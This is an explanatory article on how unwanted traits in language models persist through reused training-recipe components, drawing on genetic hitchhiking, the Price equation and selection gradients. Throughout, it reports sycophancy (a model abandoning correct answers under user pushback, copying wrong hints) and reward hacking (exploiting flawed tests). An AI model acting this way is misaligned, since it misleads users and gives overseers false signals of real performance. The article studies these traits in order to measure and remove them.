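# Unintended model traits carried along by training-recipe components that are kept for capability

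## What is hitchhiking in genetics, and what is its counterpart in model training?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and its behaviour comes mostly from how its developer trained it. The training recipe is everything that specifies that process: the datasets, reward signals and algorithms, their settings, and the order in which they run. A component is one separable part of a recipe, such as a single dataset or training environment. Developers usually carry over many components from the last model and keep the ones that raise scores on tests of coding, mathematics and other skills.

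Some of those components also leave the model with a trait (a measurable tendency in its outputs or internal activity) that nobody intended. For example, the model may flatter users, write four paragraphs where one would do, or pass a test without doing the work. A carrier component is one that developers keep for its benefit but that also produces an unwanted trait. As long as the benefit is worth having, the next model can acquire the trait too.

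Biologists found a comparable process in chromosomes decades ago and named it hitchhiking. In general terms, a trait hitchhikes when it becomes more common because it is associated with something that selection favours, not because selection favours the trait itself.

### Genes that travel together

A chromosome is a long molecule of DNA. Geneticists call a position on it a locus, and the alternative versions of the DNA at that position alleles. A neutral allele doesn't affect how many offspring its carrier leaves. A beneficial allele increases that number, so it tends to become more common over generations. Sometimes it replaces every other allele at its locus, which is called a selective sweep.

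However, parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches rather than one allele at a time, so alleles that sit close together tend to be inherited together. Geneticists call this linkage. Recombination can break it, because the two chromosomes of a pair swap segments when the body makes eggs or sperm, which can separate alleles that were on the same chromosome. The recombination fraction, written *c*, is the chance that recombination separates the alleles at two particular loci in one generation. It ranges from 0, for loci whose alleles are never separated, to 0.5, for loci so far apart that their alleles are inherited independently.

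Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, modelled hitchhiking to help explain why species with very different population sizes had surprisingly similar amounts of genetic variation. If chance alone removed neutral variation, large populations should have kept far more of it. Sweeps also remove variation, because an allele located near a favoured one gets "a lift in frequency" and displaces its rivals. *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome* (Charlesworth, 2008) traces the term to a slightly earlier paper, by Kojima and Schaffer (1967), which described two beneficial mutations rising together. Later work built on the 1974 version, in which the passenger is neutral.

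An example shows the size of the effect. Take a population of a million, in which 10% carry a neutral allele *a* and the other 90% carry its rival *A*. A beneficial mutation *B* now arises on one chromosome, which happens to carry *a*, and gives its carriers 10% more offspring. Without recombination, every later copy of *B* descends from that one chromosome and has *a* attached. When *B* reaches 100% of the population, so does *a*, having contributed nothing. With free recombination, half the copies of *B* change neighbours in every generation. While *B* is still rare the new neighbour comes from the general population, where one chromosome in ten carries *a*, and so *a* stays near 10%. For the cases in between, Maynard Smith and Haigh computed how much of its original share the rival allele keeps, which gives these end points:

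| Recombination fraction *c* | Final frequency of *a*, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | about 99% |
| 0.001 | about 88% |
| 0.005 | about 54% |
| 0.5 | about 10% |

The middle row can be reconstructed as follows. *B* needs roughly 145 generations to grow from one copy in a million to half the population. With a 0.1% chance of recombination per generation, a line of descent has about a 13% chance of recombining at least once in that time, which is very close to the fraction of its share that the rival allele keeps. Stronger selection would shorten the sweep and leave less time for recombination. As Charlesworth explains, the outcome therefore depends on the ratio of recombination to selection, which has to be well below 1 for the passenger to gain much.

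Geneticists also track the association itself. They define *D* as the frequency with which two alleles occur together, minus the frequency that chance would give (the product of their separate frequencies). With random mating and no selection, recombination shrinks *D* by the same proportion every generation:

$$D_t = D_0(1-c)^t$$

After five generations, about 95% of the association remains at *c* = 0.01 and about 3% at *c* = 0.5. In the 1974 model, which includes selection, a closely related quantity decays by the same factor. This quantity is the difference between the share of *B* chromosomes that carry *a* and the share of other chromosomes that do.

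Hitchhiking can spread even a harmful allele. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* describes monkeyflowers at a copper mine, where an allele that kills hybrid offspring became common because it was close to a locus under strong selection. Mining there began only in the 1860s, so the paper's simulations limited the sweep to 150 generations. Tightly linked alleles still rose from 5% to high frequency. The effect is most extreme in bacteria, where a sweep may eliminate variation along the whole chromosome when chromosomes do not recombine, as *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* notes.

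Selection on some genes "inevitably perturbs other genes" (Barton, 2000, *Genetic hitchhiking*), even when those other genes have no direct effect on fitness. The same effect can occur outside genetics, wherever selection acts on things whose properties come bundled together. A training recipe has many such components, although they do not pass from model to model exactly as genes pass from parent to child.

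### The stages of a training recipe

The companies behind the leading models do not publish their full training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI did publish the full recipe for its Olmo 3 models, including the data and the intermediate versions (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so these models are a good guide to how such recipes work.

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The training algorithm processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. Two shorter stages follow, one on selected material such as mathematics and code, and one on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the three stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the final evaluation.

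Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then with fragments about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a model that has also been through the later stages of training, called post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

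Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good responses. Tülu 3's recipe used about a million such pairs, most of them generated by other models, including GPT-4o.

Preference data comes next. Each example has two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one, which may come from a person or another model. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these labels to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the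 highest-scoring one. A KL penalty reduces the reward more as the model's output probabilities move further from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before the stage began.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer, for example by testing whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt, grades them, and makes the above-average ones more probable and the below-average ones less so. If two answers out of eight are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the basic version, the weight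 applies to the whole answer, including its length, tone, and any other traits.

Recipes vary a good deal from this outline. Lambert describes a pattern that became popular in 2026, in which developers train several specialist models separately and then distil them into a single student (nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4).

Training can introduce unwanted traits such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model after each stage of post-training. They asked it factual questions that it answers correctly, pushed back with lines like "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate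 rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed roughly the same after the reinforcement learning that followed. An audit of the preference data found no overt examples of sycophancy. The preference data is a carrier component because sycophancy rose in the stage that used it, but the developers had good reason to keep that stage, as Ettinger and colleagues credit preference tuning, combined with reinforcement learning, with better performance.

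Verbosity and reward hacking matter as much. Verbosity is a tendency to write longer answers than the question needs. Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn reward without doing the intended task. For example, a program might recognise the test cases and print the expected outputs.

### Four reasons a trait can persist

When a model and its successor both flatter users, the flattery may have hitchhiked through linkage. In a recipe, linkage is an association between a benefit and a trait that could in principle be broken without losing the benefit. For example, a dataset might contain excellent worked mathematics solutions that all open with a compliment. A model trained on the same solutions without the compliments should learn the mathematics just as well. Removing a trait while keeping the benefit of its carrier component is called separation, and it corresponds to recombination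 on a chromosome. Olmo 3's preference data may be a real instance. Blank and colleagues trace most of the rise in sycophancy to pairs in which a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small, far less sycophantic model wrote every rejected one, so the preferred answers were both better and more sycophantic. This is linkage if an equally capable but less sycophantic writer would have provided the same benefit.

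A benefit and an unintended trait can also share a cause, when one underlying change produces both and nobody can fully separate them. Geneticists call this pleiotropy. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations he also got floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, draw a parallel between the foxes and language models. But the breeding result alone does not show whether genes for floppy ears sat near genes for tameness or whether the same genes caused both traits.

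Soubki and colleagues' own experiment raises the same difficulty. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarded only correct answers, and put a suggested answer in each prompt. In testing, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right a quarter of the time or less. Soubki and colleagues count this as hitchhiking because they define the term by what the reward function explicitly targets. They describe the trait's growth with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. On the narrower meaning, this looks more like a case of shared cause, because copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, and the same copying produces the errors.

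Direct selection is simpler than hitchhiking because the reward or the release decision favours the trait itself. If the people who compare answers prefer those that contain compliments, a reward model will learn to score compliments highly, and training will produce more of them even if nobody at the company wants that. Deleting compliments from a dataset will not help for long, because further training with the same reward model will bring them back.

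Some traits persist by luck. Allele frequencies change at random, and they change fastest in small populations. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated that, under chance alone, the half-life of neutral variation in generations is about equal to the population size. A developer who picks from a handful of finished candidates is working with a very small population, so a quirk of the chosen run can become standard even if it had no part in the choice. Developers can check for this by repeating the run with a different random seed (the starting point for its random choices) and seeing whether the quirk comes back. Soubki and colleagues ran each of their conditions with three seeds, which is inexpensive for a model of half a billion parameters but very expensive for a frontier model.

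### Two levels of selection

All four explanations can apply at two levels. Within-run selection is the shift of probability toward highly rewarded outputs during one training run. The population is the set of answers the model might give, and each update is a generation. Between-model selection is the developers' choice of which model versions to release and which components to reuse. It starts long before a release. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used small trial models to make decisions about data, compared candidate data mixes, and ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings.

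*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the between-model level mathematically as a population of recipes in which fitter recipes leave more copies. A heritable trait of the recipes then becomes more common if it correlates with fitness. Part of the analysis assumes that fitness depends on that trait alone, which simplifies the algebra but excludes hitchhiking traits.

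Whether a trait was selected or carried along can depend on whether we look within a training run or from one model to the next. Suppose a coding environment has flawed tests. During the run, exploiting the flaw earns reward, so reward hacking is directly selected. Afterwards the developer keeps the environment because it makes models better at coding in general, and the hacking is carried along from one model to the next. The reverse can also happen. An agreeable tone might emerge during a run that rewards only correct answers, and the company might then choose to release the agreeable version because testers prefer it.

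Whether a trait hitchhikes also depends on what the developer measures. The Olmo 3 team wanted its Instruct models to be concise, so it adjusted the lengths of answers in the preference data. This was between-model selection acting directly on a trait. The headline benchmarks for the flagship model cover mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat, but none measures sycophancy, such as whether a model gives way to a mistaken user. Choosing between versions on those scores could still have raised or lowered sycophancy, but only through its association with something the benchmarks do measure, or by chance.

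## How can training strengthen a trait that the reward does not ask for?

The Price equation gives the exact amount by which a trait grows or shrinks during a training run. George Price published it in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. Soubki and colleagues derived the same equation for language models, using little more than the definition of an average.

### Deriving the Price equation

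Consider all the outputs that a model might give to a fixed set of prompts. Each output has a probability *P* before a training update and a new probability *P*′ after it. Each also has a trait score *s*, a number for how much of the trait it shows. For length, the score could be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The trait level *T* is the average score, with each output counted in proportion to its probability:

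$$T = \sum P\,s = \mathbb{E}[s]$$

With scores of 1 and 0, *T* is just the share of outputs that have the trait.

Now let *w* be the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, *P*′/*P*. An output with *w* = 1.4 has become 40% more likely. The new probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the average of *w* over the old outputs is always 1. (This assumes that the update does not introduce outputs that were impossible before.)

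After the update the score of an output may also be different, so call the new score *s*′. The new trait level is the sum of *P*′*s*′, and because *P*′ = *Pw*, this equals the average of *ws*′ over the old outputs. The change in the trait level is therefore

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[w s'] - \mathbb{E}[s]$$

Writing the new score as the old one plus a change, *s*′ = *s* + Δ*s*, gives

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[w s] - \mathbb{E}[s] + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

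Since *w* averages 1, E[*s*] is the same as E[*w*]E[*s*]. The first two terms are then E[*ws*] − E[*w*]E[*s*], which is the definition of a covariance, and the result is the Price equation:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait gained more probability than the rest, and negative when they gained less. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance term selection and the second term transmission. In biology, *w* is an organism's relative fitness, and the transmission term covers systematic differences between parents and offspring.

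The transmission term is zero for a trait that researchers score from the output text alone. A fixed scoring rule gives the same sycophantic reply the same score whichever version of the model wrote it, so Δ*s* is 0 for every output. Δ*s* may not be 0 for a trait measured inside the model, such as the strength of a pattern in its internal activity, because an update can change that activity even when the text stays the same.

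To illustrate the selection term, suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.4 and of every wrong answer by 0.6.

| Output | Probability before | *w* | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| Correct, short | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Wrong, long | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Wrong, short | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

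The share of correct answers rises from 0.50 to 0.70, as the developer wanted. The share of long answers also rises, from 0.40 to 0.48, although the update treated long and short answers alike. The covariance of *w* and *s* accounts for the entire 0.08 increase in long answers. The average of *ws* is 0.30 × 1.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.48, and subtracting the product of the averages of *w* and *s*, 1 × 0.40, gives 0.08.

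The share of long answers rose because 60% of the correct answers were long, compared with only 20% of the wrong ones. The update made correct answers more common but left those two percentages unchanged. If 40% of the answers in each group had been long, the overall share would have stayed at 40%.

Gardner also writes the covariance as the slope of the best-fit straight line relating *w* to *s*, multiplied by the variance of *s*. Here long answers have an average *w* of 1.2 and short ones about 0.87, so the slope is one third. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the product is again 0.08. Selection therefore needs variation in *s*. If the model never or always wrote long answers, the variance would be zero, and no reward could change their share by reweighting existing outputs.

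The equation holds wherever the reward comes from, whether an answer key or a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Separating direct from correlated selection

A covariance of 0.08 does not show whether training favoured length or something that tends to occur with it. A second run from the same starting point could reward length and ignore correctness. Its update would multiply the probability of each long answer by 1.2 and of each short one by about 0.87. The share of long answers would again rise from 0.40 to 0.48, with the same covariance. The share of correct answers would also rise, from 0.50 to about 0.53, because long answers are more often correct.

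In biology, the covariance between a trait and fitness cannot distinguish selection on the trait from selection on a correlated one (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014). The standard remedy, from Lande and Arnold's *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), is multiple regression, which finds the formula that best predicts fitness from several traits at once. Each trait's coefficient, called its selection gradient, is the difference in fitness associated with a one-unit difference in that trait when the other measured traits are held constant.

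In the first run the formula fits perfectly:

$$w = 0.6 + 0.8 \times \text{correct} + 0 \times \text{long}$$

The table confirms it, since a correct answer has a *w* of 1.4 whether it is long or short. With real data the pattern is rarely so plain, but the same gradients can come from variances and covariances. Correctness has a variance of 0.25, length has one of 0.24, and the covariance between them is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.10. The change in each feature is its own gradient times its variance, plus the other feature's gradient times the covariance:

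$$\text{correctness: } 0.20 = 0.25\,\beta_C + 0.10\,\beta_L$$

$$\text{length: } 0.08 = 0.10\,\beta_C + 0.24\,\beta_L$$

The only solution is a gradient of 0.8 for correctness and 0 for length. The entire rise in length is therefore the covariance between length and correctness (0.10) multiplied by the selection on correctness (0.8). For the second run, the same method gives a gradient of 0 for correctness and one third for length.

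Biologists have used the method on many wild populations. One example in CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* is the finches of Daphne Major, a Galápagos island, most of which died in a drought in 1977. The survivors were larger in several traits, including beak length and depth. The gradients indicated that selection had favoured heavier birds and deeper beaks. There was no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have increased only because it was correlated with the other traits.

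Direct and correlated selection can also work against each other. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reports selection gradients of −0.74 for wing length and +0.58 for thorax size from Lande and Arnold's analysis of bugs collected after a storm. Bugs with a larger thorax tend to have longer wings, so selection against long wings also worked against a larger thorax.

In the four-output example, a gradient of −⅓ on length would exactly cancel the push from correctness, and the share of long answers would stay at 40%. A developer might get a similar effect by adding a penalty for the trait to the reward, which Soubki and colleagues suggest but did not test. So a flat line on a chart of a trait does not rule out that training is pushing the trait in opposing directions.

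### One simulation and two small models

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation where they controlled what caused the reward. Each of its 512 prompts had 16 possible outputs. Each output had a hidden quality, drawn at random, and higher quality made it more likely to earn the reward. They then gave some outputs a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. They trained with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

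The trait rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively, although the rewards were identical in every version. It could not change when no output had it. This is hitchhiking in the strict sense, because by design the trait contributed nothing to the reward.

In the simulation, the trait's actual path also matches the sum of the covariances from each update, as it must, because the equation is an identity. The simulation is more useful for testing how many samples an estimate needs when nobody can list every output. With at least 64 sampled outputs per update, the estimate of the total change ended within about 0.005 of the true value. Getting enough samples is harder in field biology. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, warn that low statistical power may have distorted the overall picture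 of selection in nature, whereas a language model can generate more outputs on demand.

The next experiment trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on the previous section's multiple-choice arithmetic questions with suggested answers, or hints. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group trained without hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

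The sycophancy test used 512 new questions, each asked with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it is bad at arithmetic, and a model that always copies them scores 1. Without the subtraction, ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint would count as sycophancy.

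The model learned to follow wrong hints only when the training hints were right at least half the time. The group trained without hints also ended near 0. The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every group.

The third experiment tracked the internal activity of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, broke this activity down into 32,768 features, of which only a few are active at once. The experiment followed 15 of them: the five most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. A feature's score for an answer was its highest activation anywhere in that answer.

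Internal features make the transmission term a problem, because training might change how the model represents a given text. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by measuring at layer 12 and training only the later layers, so a given text produces the same layer 12 activity throughout training.

Over 20 updates, features that had been positively correlated with correctness generally became stronger, and the negatively correlated ones became weaker. The controls stayed near their starting levels overall. Across three runs, the estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98. A line fitted through them had a slope of 1.02, where 1 would mean the estimates were the right size on average.

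Since the equation must hold, a correlation of 0.98 shows that 512 sampled outputs per update were enough to estimate its terms, but it doesn't support any theory of why the features changed. The more informative finding is that a feature's correlation with correctness before training was a fair guide to which way it would move. Nobody identified what the 15 features represent, so the experiment does not show that any of them was harmful.

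When the researchers trained all the layers instead, transmission was on average 55% as large as the observed change for the five positively correlated features, but only 2% for the five negatively correlated ones. One feature became weaker overall during the first three updates even though selection was strengthening it. In fresh samples from one run, selection was +0.097 and transmission was −0.143, for a total of −0.046. Answers with the feature were becoming more common, but the updated model represented the same answers with less of it. Someone tracking only the total would have concluded that the reward was selecting against the feature.

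### When the trait helps to earn the reward

All three experiments count as hitchhiking under Soubki and colleagues' definition, which depends on how the reward is written and not on whether the trait helps to earn it. The simulation and the hint experiment differ greatly on the second point.

A model that cannot yet do the arithmetic and picks one of the four options at random will sometimes pick the hinted option. The table compares how often those picks are correct with how often its other answers are.

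| Hint accuracy in training | Hinted option is correct | Another choice is correct | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | near zero |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | near zero |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | near total |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | near total |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | near total |

The break-even point is 25%, where a hint contains no information. Above it, copying earns more reward than guessing, and the experiment's outcome fits this calculation. Solving the problems would have earned even more, but the model had at most 16 tokens for each response, which left little room for working anything out. So although the reward function never mentions hints, training came close to directly selecting for copying, which caused both the right answers in training and the wrong ones in testing.

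Regression would not reveal copying's contribution to reward in the hint experiment. If we used correctness and copying together to predict the reward, correctness would get a coefficient of 1 and copying a coefficient of 0, just as length did in the four-output example, even though the model obtained many of its correct answers by copying. Svensson describes the same arrangement in animals, where body shape affects fitness through its effect on a performance such as feeding rate. Only the feeding rate is under direct selection in the regression sense.

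A gradient of zero therefore means only that the trait adds nothing beyond the other features in the regression. The trait may still help produce those features. In the four-output example, the long answers might contain padding that good answers happened to have, or they might be long because the model writes out its steps, which helps it get more answers right. The probabilities in the table and the gradients would be the same in both cases. Only the padding case is linkage. If the model is writing out its steps, a developer who shortened the answers would lose some of the correct ones.

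The philosopher Elliott Sober describes this difference as "selection of" versus "selection for" a trait. There is selection of a trait whenever it is associated with fitness, and selection for it only when it causes the difference in fitness. Okasha and Otsuka apply these terms to the Price equation in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. A non-zero covariance between a trait and fitness establishes selection of the trait but not selection for it, because a common cause could produce both the trait and the fitness. In the simulation, quality was the common cause, so there was selection of the trait without selection for it. In the hint experiment, there was selection for copying.

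In the hint experiment, every hint in the test questions was wrong, so following one would have earned no reward. The probability of following it rose anyway, because the model applied what it had learned on other questions. This could not happen in the simulation, where each prompt had its own set of probabilities and training on one prompt did not change the others. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. The covariance on the test questions reflects which answers gained probability there, and it also counts this spillover from the training questions as selection.

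### Why the equation does not forecast

Calculating the covariance requires *w*, which depends on the model's probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues sampled answers from the old version of the model, then computed the probability of each answer under both the old and new versions. They describe the result as accounting. Okasha and Otsuka make the same point about biology, where nobody can calculate the right-hand side of the equation before observing the change on the left.

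Some biologists consider this a serious weakness. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer who, when asked how the team will win, says it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He values the equation as a general definition of selection, and thinks predictions have to come from models with more specific assumptions.

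Plant and animal breeders make such predictions. Their standard formula calculates the expected change in the next generation by multiplying the difference that selection makes among the parents by the trait's heritability. It works as long as the underlying causes remain stable. In the four-output example, the matching assumption is that 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones are long throughout training. The share of long answers is then 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of correct answers, so it cannot exceed 60%. But this forecast depends on the percentages staying fixed, and training may well change them. For instance, a model might learn to write shorter correct answers, which could not be predicted from the covariance at the first update.

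Such a forecast can fail quickly. In the GSM8K experiment, the features levelled off after about three to five updates, so extending the early trend would have predicted a much larger change than occurred. Meanwhile, the share of correct answers in the training batches kept rising, from 16% near the start to 63% near the end. Because the transmission term was zero by design, a feature could level off only if later updates no longer favoured answers that contained it.

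The accounting becomes unreliable when the two versions of the model are too far apart. In the run that trained all layers, the researchers compared the starting model directly with the model three updates later. A few of the 512 sampled answers had such large values of *w* that they dominated the average, so the sample was equivalent to only about 6 to 12 equally weighted answers. The fresh samples confirmed the opposing signs for the feature the researchers had singled out, but some other estimates were clearly inaccurate. Developers who want to account for a trait this way therefore need to save the model frequently during training.

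### Features that nobody measured

Regression can only compare the features included in it. Suppose the developer in the four-output example recorded the length of each answer but not whether it was correct. A regression on length alone would give a gradient of one third, the same as if the training rewarded length directly, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the data.

Walker (2014) examined the general problem by simulating regressions that included only some of the causal traits. If a missing trait affects fitness and is correlated with a measured one, the measured trait's coefficient is a biased estimate of its causal effect. Adding correctness to the regression fixes the four-output example, but a real run could have many other relevant properties, such as clear structure, a confident tone, or a habit of checking the result, and long answers might have more of all of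 them.

Measuring everything would not fully solve the problem either, because the effects of very strongly correlated traits are hard to separate, as Mitchell-Olds and Shaw's *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* (1987) describes. If every correct answer were long and every wrong one short, correctness and length would be identical in the data, and no regression could separate their effects. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw recommended experiments that change the trait itself, and Svensson reports that they regarded a selection gradient as a provisional hypothesis until such an experiment had confirmed it.

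Male long-tailed widowbirds, an African species, have tail feathers about half a metre long. Males with longer tails might mate more often simply because healthy males can both grow long tails and attract females. In 1982 Malte Andersson published an experiment in which he cut feathers from some males and glued them onto others, changing their tail length but not their health. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success. Soubki and colleagues cite this experiment but still present the tail as a trait correlated with fitness without increasing it. They are right that a longer tail is no sign of better survival, but mating success is a large part of fitness, so the widowbird is a better example of direct selection than of hitchhiking.

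## Do recipe components pass from model to model like linked genes?

The Price equation covers a single training run. Whether the next model has the same trait depends on which components its developers reuse and what they check before reusing them.

### What developers reuse

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete post-training recipe for Llama 3.1, Meta's family of base models. A year later, Olmo 3 included parts of it. Olmo 3's second training stage, called midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens of selected text. According to Ettinger and colleagues, 10.7 billion of those tokens are mathematics from the recipe for the previous model, OLMo 2. Another 5 billion come from Flan, an older collection of language tasks that OLMo 2 also used, and 1.1 billion come from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data. Together, these make up about a sixth of the mix. In post-training,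 four Tülu 3 sets of synthetic mathematics and coding problems supply about 255,000 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, or 12%.

Developers also reuse parts of the recipe other than data. Olmo 3 uses OLMo 2's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which the team had derived from one of OpenAI's. Olmo 3's network design and most of its settings also follow OLMo 2.

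Sometimes a model inherits the trained network itself. Olmo 3 Instruct starts from a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a trial, this starting point raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 3.3 points. It could also have left the Instruct model with a habit of reasoning at length, but the team checked and found short answers with no leftover reasoning.

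Companies with closed models say much less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch. OpenAI repeated the post-training for each update, often testing many small adjustments separately, then combining them into a single model and evaluating it for release. It does not list which components it kept from one update to the next.

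### Which tests decide what stays

The Olmo team first tested each candidate dataset for midtraining in a small trial. In the standard version, they mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a partly finished model on the mixture, and compared the result with that of the same amount of training on web text alone. For mathematics, they tried 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five. They then tested promising datasets in a full 100-billion-token mix with the strong sources from earlier rounds. The average benchmark score rose from 49.7 in the first of five main rounds to 53.1 in the last.

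These trials reveal side effects if a benchmark covers them. One dataset, made of Reddit discussions rewritten as multiple-choice questions, raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered the score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 22.4 to 21.2. The team kept the dataset anyway, at 5.9% of the final mix.

The rule for fine-tuning data was more lenient. The team trained models on a small base mix plus one extra category at a time. Nearly every dataset helped on at least one evaluation, so the team included at least a portion of each. Under such a rule, a dataset only has to improve one evaluation to be kept, and traits that the evaluations don't measure can't count against it.

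Developers also keep whole training stages that lower some scores. For the largest Tülu 3 model (405 billion parameters), preference tuning raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 30.4 to 49.8. It also lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9, and the safety score from 87.7 to 85.5. The overall average rose, and the reinforcement learning that followed more than made up the loss in mathematics and recovered about half of the loss in safety.

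Lambert and colleagues took the less common precaution of splitting their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at until the end. This split shows whether a recipe has become too specialised to the tests used to develop it. It can't reveal a trait that neither set measures, and the unseen set had no safety tests.

The Olmo team and OpenAI both relied partly on people talking to the model to notice traits they did not measure. The Olmo team used these "vibe tests" as the last step in choosing a version, to catch bad behaviour that the benchmarks might miss. OpenAI had experienced staff do the same, in addition to automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, safety tests, and trials with a small number of users. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, none of its launch evaluations specifically tracked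 sycophancy.

### When a trait-free version is worth building

A simple numerical example shows why a developer might keep a component along with its unwanted trait. The numbers are invented, and they measure everything on one scale, which real developers don't have.

Suppose a component adds *g* = 3 points of benefit and its trait subtracts *h* = 1 point. A trait-free version would keep *g*′ = 2.8 points of the benefit, but building it would take staff time and computing worth *k* = 0.5 points.

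| Choice | Actual value | Apparent value if nobody measures the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the component out | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it with its trait | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Build the trait-free version | 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 | 2.3 |

Separation is the better choice when *g*′ − *k* is greater than *g* − *h*, which rearranges to

$$h > (g - g') + k$$

The right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The trait lowers the model's value by 1 point (*h* = 1), so the developer should build the trait-free version. But a developer who doesn't measure the trait acts as if *h* were 0. The bundle then looks 0.7 points better than the trait-free version, when it is actually 0.3 points worse. The developer can therefore keep the trait without liking it or even knowing about it.

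The calculation also changes with how far ahead the developer looks. The cost *k* is paid once, whereas the trait does its damage in every model that uses the component. Over *n* releases the condition becomes

$$h > (g - g') + \frac{k}{n}$$

When a team plans for five releases instead of one, the threshold for fixing a component falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If a trait does 0.5 points of harm per release, a team that plans one release at a time will keep it every time, and after five releases it will be one point worse off than if it had fixed the component at the start.

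Measuring the trait may not be enough either, because benchmark scores are noisy. When Ettinger and colleagues evaluated the same models repeatedly, AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that much noise, two versions that truly differed by 1 point would each need about a dozen evaluations before the difference reached twice its standard error. On MMLU, where the standard deviation was about 0.2, one evaluation of each would be enough. Evaluation already took between 10% and 20% of the computing budget while the team was developing the recipe, so a dozen repeats for every suspected trait would add a lot of computing.

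Olmo 3 reports a real case in which separation was clearly worthwhile. Chat data normally contains special markers that show where each turn begins and ends. When the team used Tülu 3's data in midtraining with these markers, the model began to print them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46. The team settled on plain line breaks. In terms of the model above, *h* was very large and *k* was close to zero. The trait was also easy to notice because it sharply lowered a score the team was tracking.

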